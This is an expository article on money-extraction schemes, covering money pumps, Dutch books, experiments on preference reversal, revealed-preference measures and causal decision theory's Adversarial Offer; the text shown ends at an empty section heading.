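# Money-extraction schemes against learning agents, and the learning rules that stop them

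## What a money-extraction scheme is

A money-extraction scheme is a set or sequence of offers that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose it money it could have kept by refusing. The agent can be anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Decision theorists, who study how agents ought to choose, use these schemes to test decision rules, because a rule that leads an agent to hand over money for nothing may be flawed. The two best-known types are the money pump, which exploits the agent's preferences, and the Dutch book, which exploits the odds at which it will bet.

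In the classic examples, the agent's preferences and odds stay fixed while the seller trades with it. Later work studies learners, which are agents that face a series of offers and change how they choose based on the rewards they have received. A seller can return to a learner any number of times, so the main question is whether the learner's losses stop.

In a money-extraction scheme, the agent accepts each offer by its own standards, the offers add up to a loss, and the agent could have refused. Robbery does not count, because the victim cannot decline. Missing out on a prize does not count either, because nothing is taken from the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that any way of choosing does badly somewhere, because someone could set up a prize that goes only to agents who choose in some other way. They look instead for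 voluntary loss, where the agent loses money "in spite of having the option to walk away losing nothing".

The loss need not be certain. Oesterheld and Conitzer also apply the term to a deal in which the buyer loses 25 cents on average but sometimes comes out ahead. In the two examples that follow, the agent loses every time.

### A cycle of preferences

A classic money pump charges an agent fees to trade in a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A, and a seller charges $20 for each swap.

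| Swap | Why the agent accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | It prefers C to A | $20 |
| C for B | It prefers B to C | $40 |
| B for A | It prefers A to B | $60 |

The agent now holds A, as it did at the start, and has $60 less. The seller can begin again.

These figures come from *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), where the seller is a university dean and the items are contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The preferences are less odd than they look when written as letters, because a candidate might give up $500 for each step up in rank but think $1,000 too much to give up for both.

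The fee can be very small. The textbook chapter *Risk* uses a fee of a penny a swap, so each trip round the cycle costs the agent three pence, and the trips continue until the agent has no money left. Gustafsson argues that some fee should always work, because an agent that strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin and will pay something within that margin. If even the smallest coin is too much, the seller can instead ask for a small chance of winning that coin.

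The agent in the table treats each swap as if it were its only choice, which decision theorists call myopic choice. An agent that knows the whole series in advance can work backwards from the end. Suppose only the last swap carries a fee. The agent foresees that once it holds B, it will pay to get A back. Accepting B would therefore leave it with A minus the fee, and it prefers C to that. So it swaps A for C, refuses B, and pays nothing.

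Foresight defeats that order of offers, but the seller can choose another. In a version that Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the agent again starts with A, and the first offer is to pay a small fee, keep A and hear no more. If the agent refuses, the seller will offer B for A, free of charge. If it refuses that as well, the seller will offer C for A, also free. The agent reasons from the end:

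1. At the last offer it would take C, because it prefers C to A.
2. Refusing B therefore means getting C. It prefers B to C, so it would take B.
3. Refusing to pay the fee therefore means getting B. It prefers A to B, even after a small fee, so it pays.

If the agent had turned down all three offers, it would have kept both A and the fee. It pays because it can predict its later choices and wants to prevent them. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the agent irrational.

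### Two bets on rain

The next scheme requires only inconsistent probabilities, not a cycle. Suppose an agent assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. A bookmaker sells two bets for $0.60 each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it does not. By the agent's own probabilities, each bet is worth 0.6 × $1 = $0.60, which equals its price, so the agent finds both acceptable and buys them.

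| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Bet on no rain | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The agent has paid $1.20 for a pair of bets that will return exactly $1, so the bookmaker gains 20 cents without having to predict the weather. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own odds but together lose the agent money whatever happens.

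*Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general form. A bet has a stake *S*, the amount the buyer collects if the bet wins, and a betting quotient *q*, the fraction of the stake that the buyer pays. The buyer gains *S* − *qS* if the bet wins and loses *qS* if it doesn't. Suppose exactly one of two outcomes must happen, and bets on them have quotients *q*₁ and *q*₂. Buying both bets costs (*q*₁ + *q*₂)*S* and returns *S*, so the buyer's sure loss is (*q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1)*S*. For the rain bets, that is $0.20. In a milder case from a supplement in the same encyclopedia, the agent gives each side 51%, pays $1.02 for both bets and loses $0.02.

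The bookmaker can also guarantee a profit when the quotients add up to less than 1, by buying the bets instead of selling them. An agent that gives 40% to rain and 40% to no rain will sell a $1 bet on each outcome for $0.40. It collects $0.80 and owes $1 whether or not it rains, so it loses $0.20.

The rain example is one case of the Dutch Book theorem. Whenever a set of betting quotients breaks the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a net loss. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955: if the quotients obey the axioms, no such set of bets exists, provided one restricts which bets count (to finitely many, for instance). Other Dutch books exploit how a forecaster changes its odds as evidence comes in. In every case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an agent can prevent the loss by refusing to bet.

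### Origins

The Dutch book is the older idea. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing, in his essay "Truth and Probability", that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have a book made against them. In 1937 the statistician Bruno de Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting quotients and called them incoherent when they are open to a sure loss. The first money pump appeared in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), in a story about a Mr. S., who is choosing among three professorships. He pays a cynical department head $25 to move from the assistant to the associate post and another $25 to move up to the full professorship. The story ends with the department head offering him the assistant post again. Davidson and colleagues credited Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with the inspiration. Gustafsson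 doubts that they meant a money pump in the full sense, in which the victim pays for something it could have kept for free. Their main complaint was that Mr. S. cannot make a rational choice, because whichever job he takes, there is another he prefers. Both names came later than the ideas. Gustafsson traces "Dutch book" to Lehman's 1955 paper and "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

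### The repeated setting

To study whether experience ends the losses, we need a model in which an agent can learn from experience. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses a simple one. In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It can learn from that reward before the next round. The options may differ from round to round and may depend on the agent's earlier choices. The model includes only the reward the agent received, not the rewards other options would have given.

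The learner's task in this model is to get the highest reward in each round, regardless of how its choice affects later rounds. This makes the task myopic, much like the choices of the agent who pays $60 to the dean.

A safe option is a choice that guarantees the agent at least a known payoff. When an agent deals with a seller, the safe option is usually to refuse. The guaranteed minimum can change from round to round, and Oesterheld and colleagues write it as *L*ₜ for round *t*.

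Money has to go onto the scale from 0 to 1. If the agent can gain or lose at most $1 in a round, a convenient rule is

reward = (1 + gain in dollars) / 2

so that losing $1 gives 0, refusing gives 0.5, and gaining $1 gives 1. Buying both rain bets loses $0.20 and gives 0.4. With larger sums one divides by a larger number. If at most $100 can change hands in a round, and a full trip round the dean's cycle counts as one round, the trip costs $60 and gives a reward of 0.2, while refusing still gives 0.5.

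In this translation, the reward counts only money. An agent with cyclic preferences likes every swap when it makes it, so if the reward included that liking, every fee would look well spent. The scale also needs a fixed limit on how much the agent can lose in one round, and it ignores bankruptcy, so an agent that has lost every round so far faces the next with the same scale. Real agents can run out of money. The *Risk* chapter describes an investor who repeatedly puts everything into startups that have a 20% chance of returning ten times the money and otherwise return nothing. The expected payback is double the investment each time, but after ten rounds the investor is bankrupt with a probability above 99.9999%.

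### Averages in the limit

Results about learners in this setting concern the average reward per round, which is the sum of the rewards from round 1 to round *T* divided by *T*, as *T* grows without bound. Suppose refusing always pays 0.5. A learner earns at least 0.5 on average in the limit if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a round after which its average never falls below 0.5 − ε. With a margin of 0.01, which is two cents on the $1 scale, the average must eventually stay at 0.49 or above. With a margin of 0.001, it must eventually stay at 0.499 or above, though that may take far longer.

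The definition concerns only the limit of the learner's average loss, not how quickly the average approaches it. For coin tossing, by contrast, that speed can be calculated. *Risk* gives a 0.999 chance that tails make up between 45% and 55% of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. A learner could lose $1 in each of its first million rounds, refuse every offer after that, and still meet the definition, though its average loss would take 100 million rounds to fall to one cent.

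In that case the losses eventually stop, but the standard doesn't require them to. For example, an agent could lose $1 in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and refuse in all the others.

| Rounds played | Total loss | Loss per round | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 | 10 cents | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | $100 | 1 cent | 0.495 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.1 cents | 0.4995 |

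After *T* rounds the agent has lost about √*T* dollars, a total that grows without limit. But the losing rounds become rarer, so the average loss per round, about 1/√*T* dollars, shrinks towards zero. The agent's average reward therefore approaches 0.5, which is as good as refusing every time. An agent that loses $1 in every tenth round forever fails the standard, because its average reward stays near 0.45.

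Oesterheld and colleagues write that their learners avoid Dutch books "(in the limit)". An agent can meet this standard and still lose money forever. For example, it could buy both rain bets in every round whose number is a perfect square, losing 20 cents each time, and refuse them in all other rounds.

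## Why repeated exploitation counts against a way of choosing

Gustafsson bases the case against cyclic preferences on a narrower kind of loss than losing money to a clever seller, because that alone does not make an agent irrational. In a money-pump argument, an otherwise rational agent breaks a supposed rule of rational preference, such as the rule against cycles. In some possible situation, the agent then pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

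In a proper money pump, the agent knows the whole series of offers before the first one arrives. This matters because a seller who knows more than the buyer can take money from almost anyone. For example, a dealer who hides a car's faults profits from the buyer's ignorance, and we learn nothing about the buyer's preferences from the sale.

The argument uses two principles to get from the payment to the charge of irrationality. The first, which Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability, is that a rational agent does not knowingly pay for what it could have kept by turning down every offer. The second, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, is that if certain preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson's reason is that an agent's rationality should not depend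 on whom it happens to meet. On this view, cyclic preferences are irrational even if few deans trade contracts for cash. The argument does not show that such preferences are likely to cost anyone money.

### An agent that looks ahead

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that an agent with foresight will see where the trades lead and stop. The agent in the previous section did this when it worked back from the last swap, took C and refused B. Decision theorists call this method backward induction.

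Wlodek Rabinowicz answered in 2000 with a seller who repeats any offer the agent refuses. Over three rounds, the seller offers the usual trades (C for A, then B for C, then A for B plus a small fee). In the last round the agent accepts any offer, because each trade gives it something it prefers. One round earlier, refusing would only delay the trade, and the agent prefers the outcome of accepting at once. In the first round, accepting leads to A minus the fee and refusing leads to B. The agent prefers A minus the fee, so it makes all three trades and pays the fee.

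This scheme's weak point is that backward induction requires the agent to predict what it would do after a choice it regards as irrational. An agent that has just chosen irrationally has some reason to doubt its next choice too. Suppose the agent expects that accepting the first offer would lead to a later blunder that leaves it with C, while refusing would lead to B. Refusing is then rational, and the agent keeps its money. Assuming that the agent is rational does not rule out the blunder, because it would happen only after an irrational acceptance.

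*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removed the weak point by reversing the structure. Its scheme is the Upfront Money Pump from the previous section, in which an agent that holds A can pay a small fee to keep it (offer 1), swap it for B (offer 2) or swap it for C (offer 3). The agent receives each later offer only if it has refused the one before.

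Backward induction recommends accepting at each point, and no choice ever follows an acceptance. The agent therefore never has to predict its own conduct after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, at the points it can reach by rational choices. They then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose it is rational to refuse offer 1. The agent then arrives at offer 2 still rational and still trusting itself.
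2. Suppose it is also rational to refuse offer 2. The agent would expect to take C at offer 3. But it prefers B to C, and it can have B now, so refusing offer 2 is not rational after all. At offer 2 it would take B.
3. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to B. The agent prefers A minus the fee to B, so refusing offer 1 is not rational either, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.

The agent must therefore pay, and the fee can be large. Suppose the agent would still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the preferred item cost one cent more than the other, however much both cost. The seller can then plan to offer A for $1,000,000.02, B for $1,000,000.01, C for $1,000,000.00, A for $999,999.99, and so on down to C for one cent. The agent prefers each offer to the next, so it accepts the first and pays over a million dollars for what it already had. The seller never has to make the other hundred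 million offers. This is a strong assumption, since few agents would keep the same one-cent trade-offs while facing ruin.

The philosopher Tom Dougherty designed another scheme, which does not rely on backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The seller offers three trades: a unit of C for a unit of A, a unit of B for a unit of C, and a unit of A for a unit of B plus a fee. Each trade improves the agent's holdings whether or not it makes the others, but all three together leave it with its original goods, minus the fee. The scheme works only if the goods come in interchangeable units and the value of an extra unit does not depend on how many the agent already has. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that it fails if accepting one trade can change how the agent behaves at the next.

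### Replies to the argument

An agent could decide at the outset to refuse every offer and then stick to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and it works in the Upfront Money Pump because the agent keeps A and never pays the fee. Gustafsson questions how the agent can make the last refusal. At offer 3 it holds A but prefers C, which is free, and no further offers are coming, so refusing means acting against its own preference at the moment of choice. A defender can say that the plan as a whole leaves the agent better off than having no plan. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason at offer 1, when the alternative was paying the fee, but that by offer 3 the alternative is C.

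The agent might instead change its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants C. Gustafsson regards that as conceding the point, because the agent had to give up its cyclic preferences to be safe. Or the agent might bind itself so that it cannot accept later offers, but that adds an option the original series did not include, and a seller could choose a case where binding is expensive. These objections are strong if the question is whether each choice is rational, but they have less force for someone who judges ways of choosing by what they earn, since the resolute agent keeps its money every time.

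An agent that remembers it once held A might also avoid exploitation by refusing to pay to get it back. In the dean's office it would stop after two swaps, because it prefers the associate professorship to a full professorship that it could have kept without paying. Gustafsson answers that the chance of having A for free is gone by then, whatever the agent does, so the agent is basing its choice on a sunk cost. In the Upfront Money Pump the agent is in a similar position at offer 1, because it can already predict that it won't keep A for free. Gustafsson also warns against describing outcomes too finely. If "A" and "A when I could have had it for nothing" always count as different things, one can redescribe any sequence of choices as consistent, and no rule of preference forbids anything.

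One can also accept that the agent pays and still defend its preferences, because some cycles look sensible. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three, which completes the cycle.

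Regret can produce cycles too. In regret theory, people care about how an outcome compares with what the rejected option would have given them, so the appeal of an option depends on what it is compared with. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews four experiments that tested this with 576 people. Each set of choices paired three options in turn, typically a long shot at a larger prize, a better chance of a smaller one, and a sure sum. Of 1,856 such sets, 13.9% formed a cycle in the direction that regret theory predicts and 2.9% in the other direction. Random error alone would not easily produce such an imbalance. Braga notes that if expected regret is a legitimate part of a rational decision, one should not assume that rational preferences are free of cycles.

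Someone who takes this view can say that an agent in the Upfront Money Pump does the best it can, because paying the fee is the better option given what it would choose later. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational but blames the preferences, which leave the agent unable to keep A for free. Blaming the preferences relies on the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, and a critic can reject that principle and say that reasonable preferences may do badly against an exploiter. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether being exploitable shows any irrationality at all.

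Critics have also objected that the argument would make even a preference for more money over less irrational. Suppose a seller pays an agent a little more each time it accepts an offer, without end, but an agent who accepts every offer must give everything back and pay a penalty. An agent that prefers more money to less seems bound to accept each time, and so to lose. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight would not accept every offer. If it expected to go on accepting forever, it would see that the first acceptance led to a loss, and it would refuse. But if it stops at any point, it misses a larger sum it could have had, and Gustafsson concedes that no agent can avoid this. He therefore treats paying for nothing, rather than missing a gain, as the sign of irrationality.

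### What repetition adds

Much of this dispute concerns a single encounter that may never happen. If the encounter recurs, critics of the agent no longer have to claim that a merely possible loss is enough to show that its preferences are flawed.

Losses add up when the exploitation is repeated. An agent that pays the dean $60 for a trip round the cycle might not mind losing that much once, but a hundred trips cost $6,000. Repetition also gives sellers a reason to seek the agent out, so meeting one is no longer a matter of luck. Suppose it costs $500 to find out what an agent prefers and to arrange the right offers. Nobody would spend that to collect $60 once, but if the agent pays on every trip, the seller is in profit by the ninth. An agent with a reputation for paying will also attract other sellers, who can skip the research.

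Repetition also changes what the agent can know. On the first trip it may have no idea that a third offer is coming, and by Gustafsson's own standard its loss then shows only that the seller knew more. By the twentieth trip it has seen the same offers arrive in the same order nineteen times and has ended each trip poorer. It can now avoid the loss just by noticing that accepting the first swap has always led to one, without using backward induction or having any view about how it would behave after a mistake. If it still pays, ignorance of the later offers no longer explains its loss.

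That reasoning assumes that the agent cares how much money it has at the end and can recognise the situation when it returns. A seller can change the items, the order or the wording, and what the agent learned about three particular contracts will not help with three others.

However, a learner should not treat every loss as a fault. An agent that refuses all unfamiliar offers never loses money to a seller, but it also never discovers which offers are good. Suppose a machine either gains its user $1 on every play or loses $1 on every play, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it is the good kind. A single play is a poor bet, with an expected loss of 80 cents. But if the agent can play up to 50 times, it can play once, stop if it loses, and keep playing if it wins. This plan has a 90% chance of losing $1 and a 10% chance of gaining $50, for an average gain of $4.10. Most agents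 that follow this sensible plan will lose a dollar, but an agent that plays again after losing has failed to learn that its machine is the bad kind.

People seem to pay for information in this way. In *Valuing Pathogenic Risk*, Shogren, Stamland and colleagues describe an experiment that sold three goods in four auctions over two weeks. Bids for candy bars and mangos showed no statistically detectable change, but the premium for irradiated pork, which most bidders had never tried, fell by half. Shogren and colleagues conclude that the early bids for pork included a payment for finding out whether one likes it. If the novelty of the auction had raised the bids, those for candy bars and mangos should have fallen too.

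### Trading against people in the laboratory

Economists have used an inconsistency called preference reversal to test whether losses teach people to be consistent. In a typical experiment, people consider two bets with nearly equal expected value. In one pair used in several experiments, the safer bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

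To get honest prices, experimenters ask for the lowest sum at which the subject would sell a bet and then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the subject's price, the subject sells for the amount offered; otherwise the subject plays the bet. The stated price determines only whether the subject sells, so exaggerating it gains the subject nothing. In a 1979 experiment by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, subjects who played for real money still chose the safer bet while pricing the long shot higher in 26.4% of all cases. They made the opposite reversal in 8.4%.

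Someone who chooses the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the long shot is open to a money pump. Suppose this person prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. A trader sells them the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safer bet, which they prefer, and buys the safer bet back for $3. The person now holds no bets and has lost $2.

If no trader exploits it, the inconsistency may cost very little. Braga reports an estimate by the economist Glenn Harrison that it cost subjects about 0.6 cents a decision in a replication of Grether and Plott's experiment, too little to make careful thought worthwhile. Braga objects that nobody can observe the true cost, because it depends on what the bet is worth to the subject, and that the true cost could easily be several times larger. Either way, a trader who takes the whole difference between the two prices makes the cost larger and more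 obvious.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, were early to trade against subjects in this way. Braga notes that they looked at the total number of inconsistencies without separating the common kind of reversal from its opposite. This matters because random slips produce reversals in both directions, while a real bias produces mostly one kind. A later reanalysis, *Preference Reversals* by Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, found that when subjects have a monetary reason to answer truthfully, a model of stable preferences plus random error fits the data as well as any model could. Some of what a trader exploits may therefore be carelessness.

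In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990), subjects whose choices and prices conflicted had to go through a cycle of trades that lost them money, and then faced the same tasks again. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that these subjects quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided the trap when they met new pairs of bets, so they had learned more than the right answer to one question.

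Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, asked whether people apply what they learn from being exploited to choices where no one exploits them. As Shogren and colleagues describe the design, each subject made decisions in two settings on a computer for 15 rounds. In one group, no trading took place in either setting. In the other three groups, the computer began after round 5 to money-pump subjects who reversed their preferences in the first setting, but it did not do this in the second. The second setting involved real money for one of these groups, imaginary money for another, and imaginary environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear, for the third.

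Without pumping, subjects reversed their preferences about 33% of the time, and the rate did not fall over the 15 rounds. When the computer pumped them in the first setting and the second setting used real money, reversals in the second setting fell to about 20% after 11 rounds and about 10% after 15. The effect was also strong with imaginary money, but weaker with the environmental experiences.

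Subjects became consistent by changing their prices rather than their choices, mostly by lowering the price of the long shot. Loomes and colleagues report a follow-up by Cherry and Shogren in which pumped subjects also put lower values on low-probability bets unrelated to preference reversal. They may have learned to distrust long shots, which happens to remove this particular inconsistency, without learning to keep choices and prices consistent in general. The follow-up also found that subjects improved when the experimenters only explained money pumps with imaginary examples, without taking any money from them.

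The subjects in these experiments had less freedom than the agent in a true money-extraction scheme. Once they had stated their choices and prices, the trades followed automatically, and they could protect themselves only by answering differently next time. The loss also came within minutes of the answers that caused it, with no other apparent explanation. Loomes and colleagues point out that such open pumping is rare outside the laboratory except in confidence tricks. People probably resist those by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail, rather than by making their preferences consistent. Fifteen rounds are also too few to tell whether the remaining 10% would disappear or persist.

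Evidence from settings without a money pump is mixed. Loomes and colleagues had people trade repeatedly in experimental markets where no one exploited individual inconsistencies. The gap between the prices at which people would buy and sell the same thing shrank with experience, but preference reversal did not. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, found considerable evidence that market experience makes individuals more rational. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, eliminated reversals by letting subjects watch the bets being played before they decided. People can therefore learn to choose consistently without losing money first, but they do not reliably learn it from ordinary trading.

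### Measuring the pump in purchase records

Outside the laboratory, economists can calculate how much a trader could have taken from a shopper from what the shopper bought and at what prices. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) give an example in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* with two bundles of goods X and Y. Bundle 1 contains one unit of X and two of Y, and bundle 2 contains two of X and one of Y.

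| Prices | Cost of bundle 1 | Cost of bundle 2 | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1: X $1, Y $2 | $5 | $4 | Bundle 1 |
| Period 2: X $2, Y $1 | $4 | $5 | Bundle 2 |

The shopper spends $10 but could have bought the same two bundles in the other order for $8. A trader who knows the shopper's plans can collect the difference. In each period, the trader sells the shopper the bundle they want for $5 and buys the other one for $4. At the end, the trader has bought and sold the same goods and is $2 richer.

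With more periods, the trader looks for the most profitable way to reorder the purchases. Write **p**ₜ for the list of prices in period *t* and **x**ₜ for the bundle the shopper buys then. If the trader acquires bundle **x**_σ(*t*) in period *t*, where σ is some reordering of the periods, the profit is

Σₜ **p**ₜ · (**x**ₜ − **x**_σ(*t*))

Here **p** · **x** is the cost of bundle **x** at prices **p**. Lanier and colleagues call the highest profit from any reordering the total money pump. It is zero exactly when the purchases fit a shopper with a fixed utility function, measured in money, who in every period buys the bundle with the greatest utility minus cost.

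A total above zero also measures how far the shopper falls short of that ideal. Under any candidate utility function, there is a gap in each period between the best available result and the one the shopper got. Lanier and colleagues prove that the smallest possible sum of these gaps, over all well-behaved utility functions, equals the total money pump. It is also the least the shopper can have overspent to reach the same total utility. So on the most charitable reading of the shopper's tastes, the shopper in the example wasted $2, even if no trader ever appears.

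Earlier measures are narrower than the total money pump. Echenique and colleagues in 2011 used the mean or median profit over the separate trading cycles in the data, and Smeulders and colleagues in 2013 used the profit from the most profitable single cycle. Both groups also counted only violations of a weaker test of consistency. The total money pump covers the whole record, so it is never smaller than either measure.

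All these measures assume that tastes stay the same. A family that buys more ice cream in summer, when the price is higher, could show a positive money pump without wasting anything. A positive figure can also come from bad information. The shopper in the example buys more of each good when it is expensive, as someone with ordinary tastes would if prices alternated and they always relied on the previous period's prices. Lanier and colleagues show that enough data will still reveal what such shoppers want if the prices they have in mind follow the same distribution as the true ones.

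A trader who cannot predict the next price or purchase, and knows only how often each price list and each bundle occurs, still earns as much per period in the long run as one who foresees everything. If the two price lists in the example came up at random and equally often, and the shopper always bought the more expensive bundle, either trader would make an average of $1 a period. This income depends on the shopper's habits, and would stop if the shopper noticed the pattern and bought the cheaper bundle each time.

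## A buyer who keeps losing and does not learn

The laboratory subjects who lost money to a computer had inconsistent preferences, and many learned to protect themselves. An agent that follows causal decision theory can lose money repeatedly even if it has consistent preferences and probabilities and fully understands how the seller works. Under this theory, an agent should choose by what an act would cause, holding fixed everything the act cannot influence.

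*Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a formula for the theory by the philosopher David Lewis. Let *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on be the different ways in which the things the agent cares about might depend causally on its act. The expected utility of an act *A* is then

*EU*(*A*) = Σᵢ *P*(*K*ᵢ) *U*(*K*ᵢ and *A*)

where *P* is the agent's probability and *U* is how much it values the result. The probability *P*(*K*ᵢ) is the same for every act. The main rival, evidential decision theory, uses the probability of each state given that the agent performs the act. The two theories disagree when an act is a sign of something that it does not cause.

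The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and taking the transparent box adds $1,000. An evidential reasoner takes only the opaque box and usually ends up with much more money. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Nobody takes money from the causal reasoner in Newcomb's problem, so Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case where someone does.

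### The Adversarial Offer

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected it not to take, filling both if she expected it to buy nothing. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. The buyer has no source of randomness that the seller cannot predict.

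The box that the buyer takes contains money only if the seller predicted wrongly. Buying a box therefore gives the buyer an average result of

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

while refusing costs nothing.

A causal reasoner does a different calculation, because its choice today cannot change what the seller did yesterday. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be its probabilities that she predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money if she predicted no purchase or box 2, which has probability *p*₀ + *p*₂. For box 2 the probability is *p*₀ + *p*₁. Since *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to 1,

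(*p*₀ + *p*₂) + (*p*₀ + *p*₁) = 1 + *p*₀ ≥ 1

so at least one of the boxes has a probability of ½ or more of containing money. By the causal calculation, buying that box has an expected gain of at least

½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the prediction was no purchase, a 50% chance that it was box 1 and a 40% chance that it was box 2. It then thinks box 2 has a 60% chance of containing $3, and buys it because it expects to gain 80 cents. Once it has paid, it knows which box it chose, concludes that the box is probably empty, and values it at 75 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer can foresee this regret and still buys.

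The seller can profit from any accuracy above one half, so the scheme works even if no one can predict a careful reasoner with 75% accuracy. Suppose she is right with probability ½ + ε and puts *M* dollars in the boxes instead of $3. The causal reasoner will expect a gain from at least one box if *M*/2 is more than $1, and the seller profits on average if (½ − ε)*M* is less than $1. Any *M* between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) meets both conditions. With 55% accuracy, she could use $2.10. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents, and the seller makes an average of 5.5 cents a sale.

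Many buyers are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a program that makes no random choices, a seller who has its code can predict it perfectly by running a copy.

The buyer might instead toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller cannot predict the coin, she is right only half the time, and the buyer gains 50 cents on average. But causal decision theory gives the buyer no reason to toss the coin, because the causal expected value of a toss is the average of the two boxes' values, which is never more than the value of the better box. The buyer is willing to toss only when the boxes look equally good, and the seller may be able to break the tie by adding a cent to one of them.

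Some causal theorists therefore also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning it still looks best once the agent knows it will make that choice. Without a coin, the buyer has no ratifiable option in the Adversarial Offer. If it knows it will take box 1, box 2 looks better, and if it knows it will refuse, both boxes look full, so buying one looks better. If the buyer has an unpredictable coin, using it to choose between the boxes with equal probability is ratifiable.

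A seller can punish coin tosses by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts one. Tossing is then no longer ratifiable, because a buyer who knows it will toss would rather buy nothing. But Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that an ordinary causal reasoner might still escape by refusing to buy, if it thinks the seller probably predicted a toss. They therefore describe a seller who watches the buyer and empties the boxes if she sees it toss a coin. Tossing now causes an expected loss of about $1, so a causal reasoner does not toss, and the original scheme works again. A buyer who randomises without the seller detecting it could still profit.

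Another way to avoid the loss is to be more cautious. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Box 1 is probably empty under one set and box 2 under another, so the buyer refuses to buy either. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is $1,000 better under every set. This stops the loss, but a buyer with the same sets of probabilities would also refuse if the seller were only guessing, when buying a box would gain 50 cents on average.

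*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) examines a different kind of caution, aversion to risk. It discusses the Frustrater, a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells in which an agent takes either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. A predictor has put all $100 in one box if she expects the agent to take the other, or $50 in each if she expects it to take the envelope. The boxes always average $50, so a risk-neutral causal reasoner never takes the envelope. Solomon considers a risk-averse one that weights each improvement on the worst outcome by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected it to take the envelope and a 25% chance for each box, it values each box at $31.25 and takes the envelope. Solomon takes no position on whether such risk aversion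 is rational. Causal theorists who think it is can adopt it, and those who don't can dismiss the intuition that favours the envelope.

The same squaring can protect a buyer in the Adversarial Offer. If each box has a 50% chance of containing $3, buying one is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and the buyer refuses. But a more accurate seller can offer a larger prize. With 90% accuracy and $5 in the boxes, the buyer sees a gain of at least 0.25 × $5 − $1 = $0.25 on one of them, while the seller pays out an average of 50 cents and keeps the rest of the $1 price. Against this buyer, a seller needs to be right more than 75% of the time instead of just over half.

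### Paying to avoid the offer

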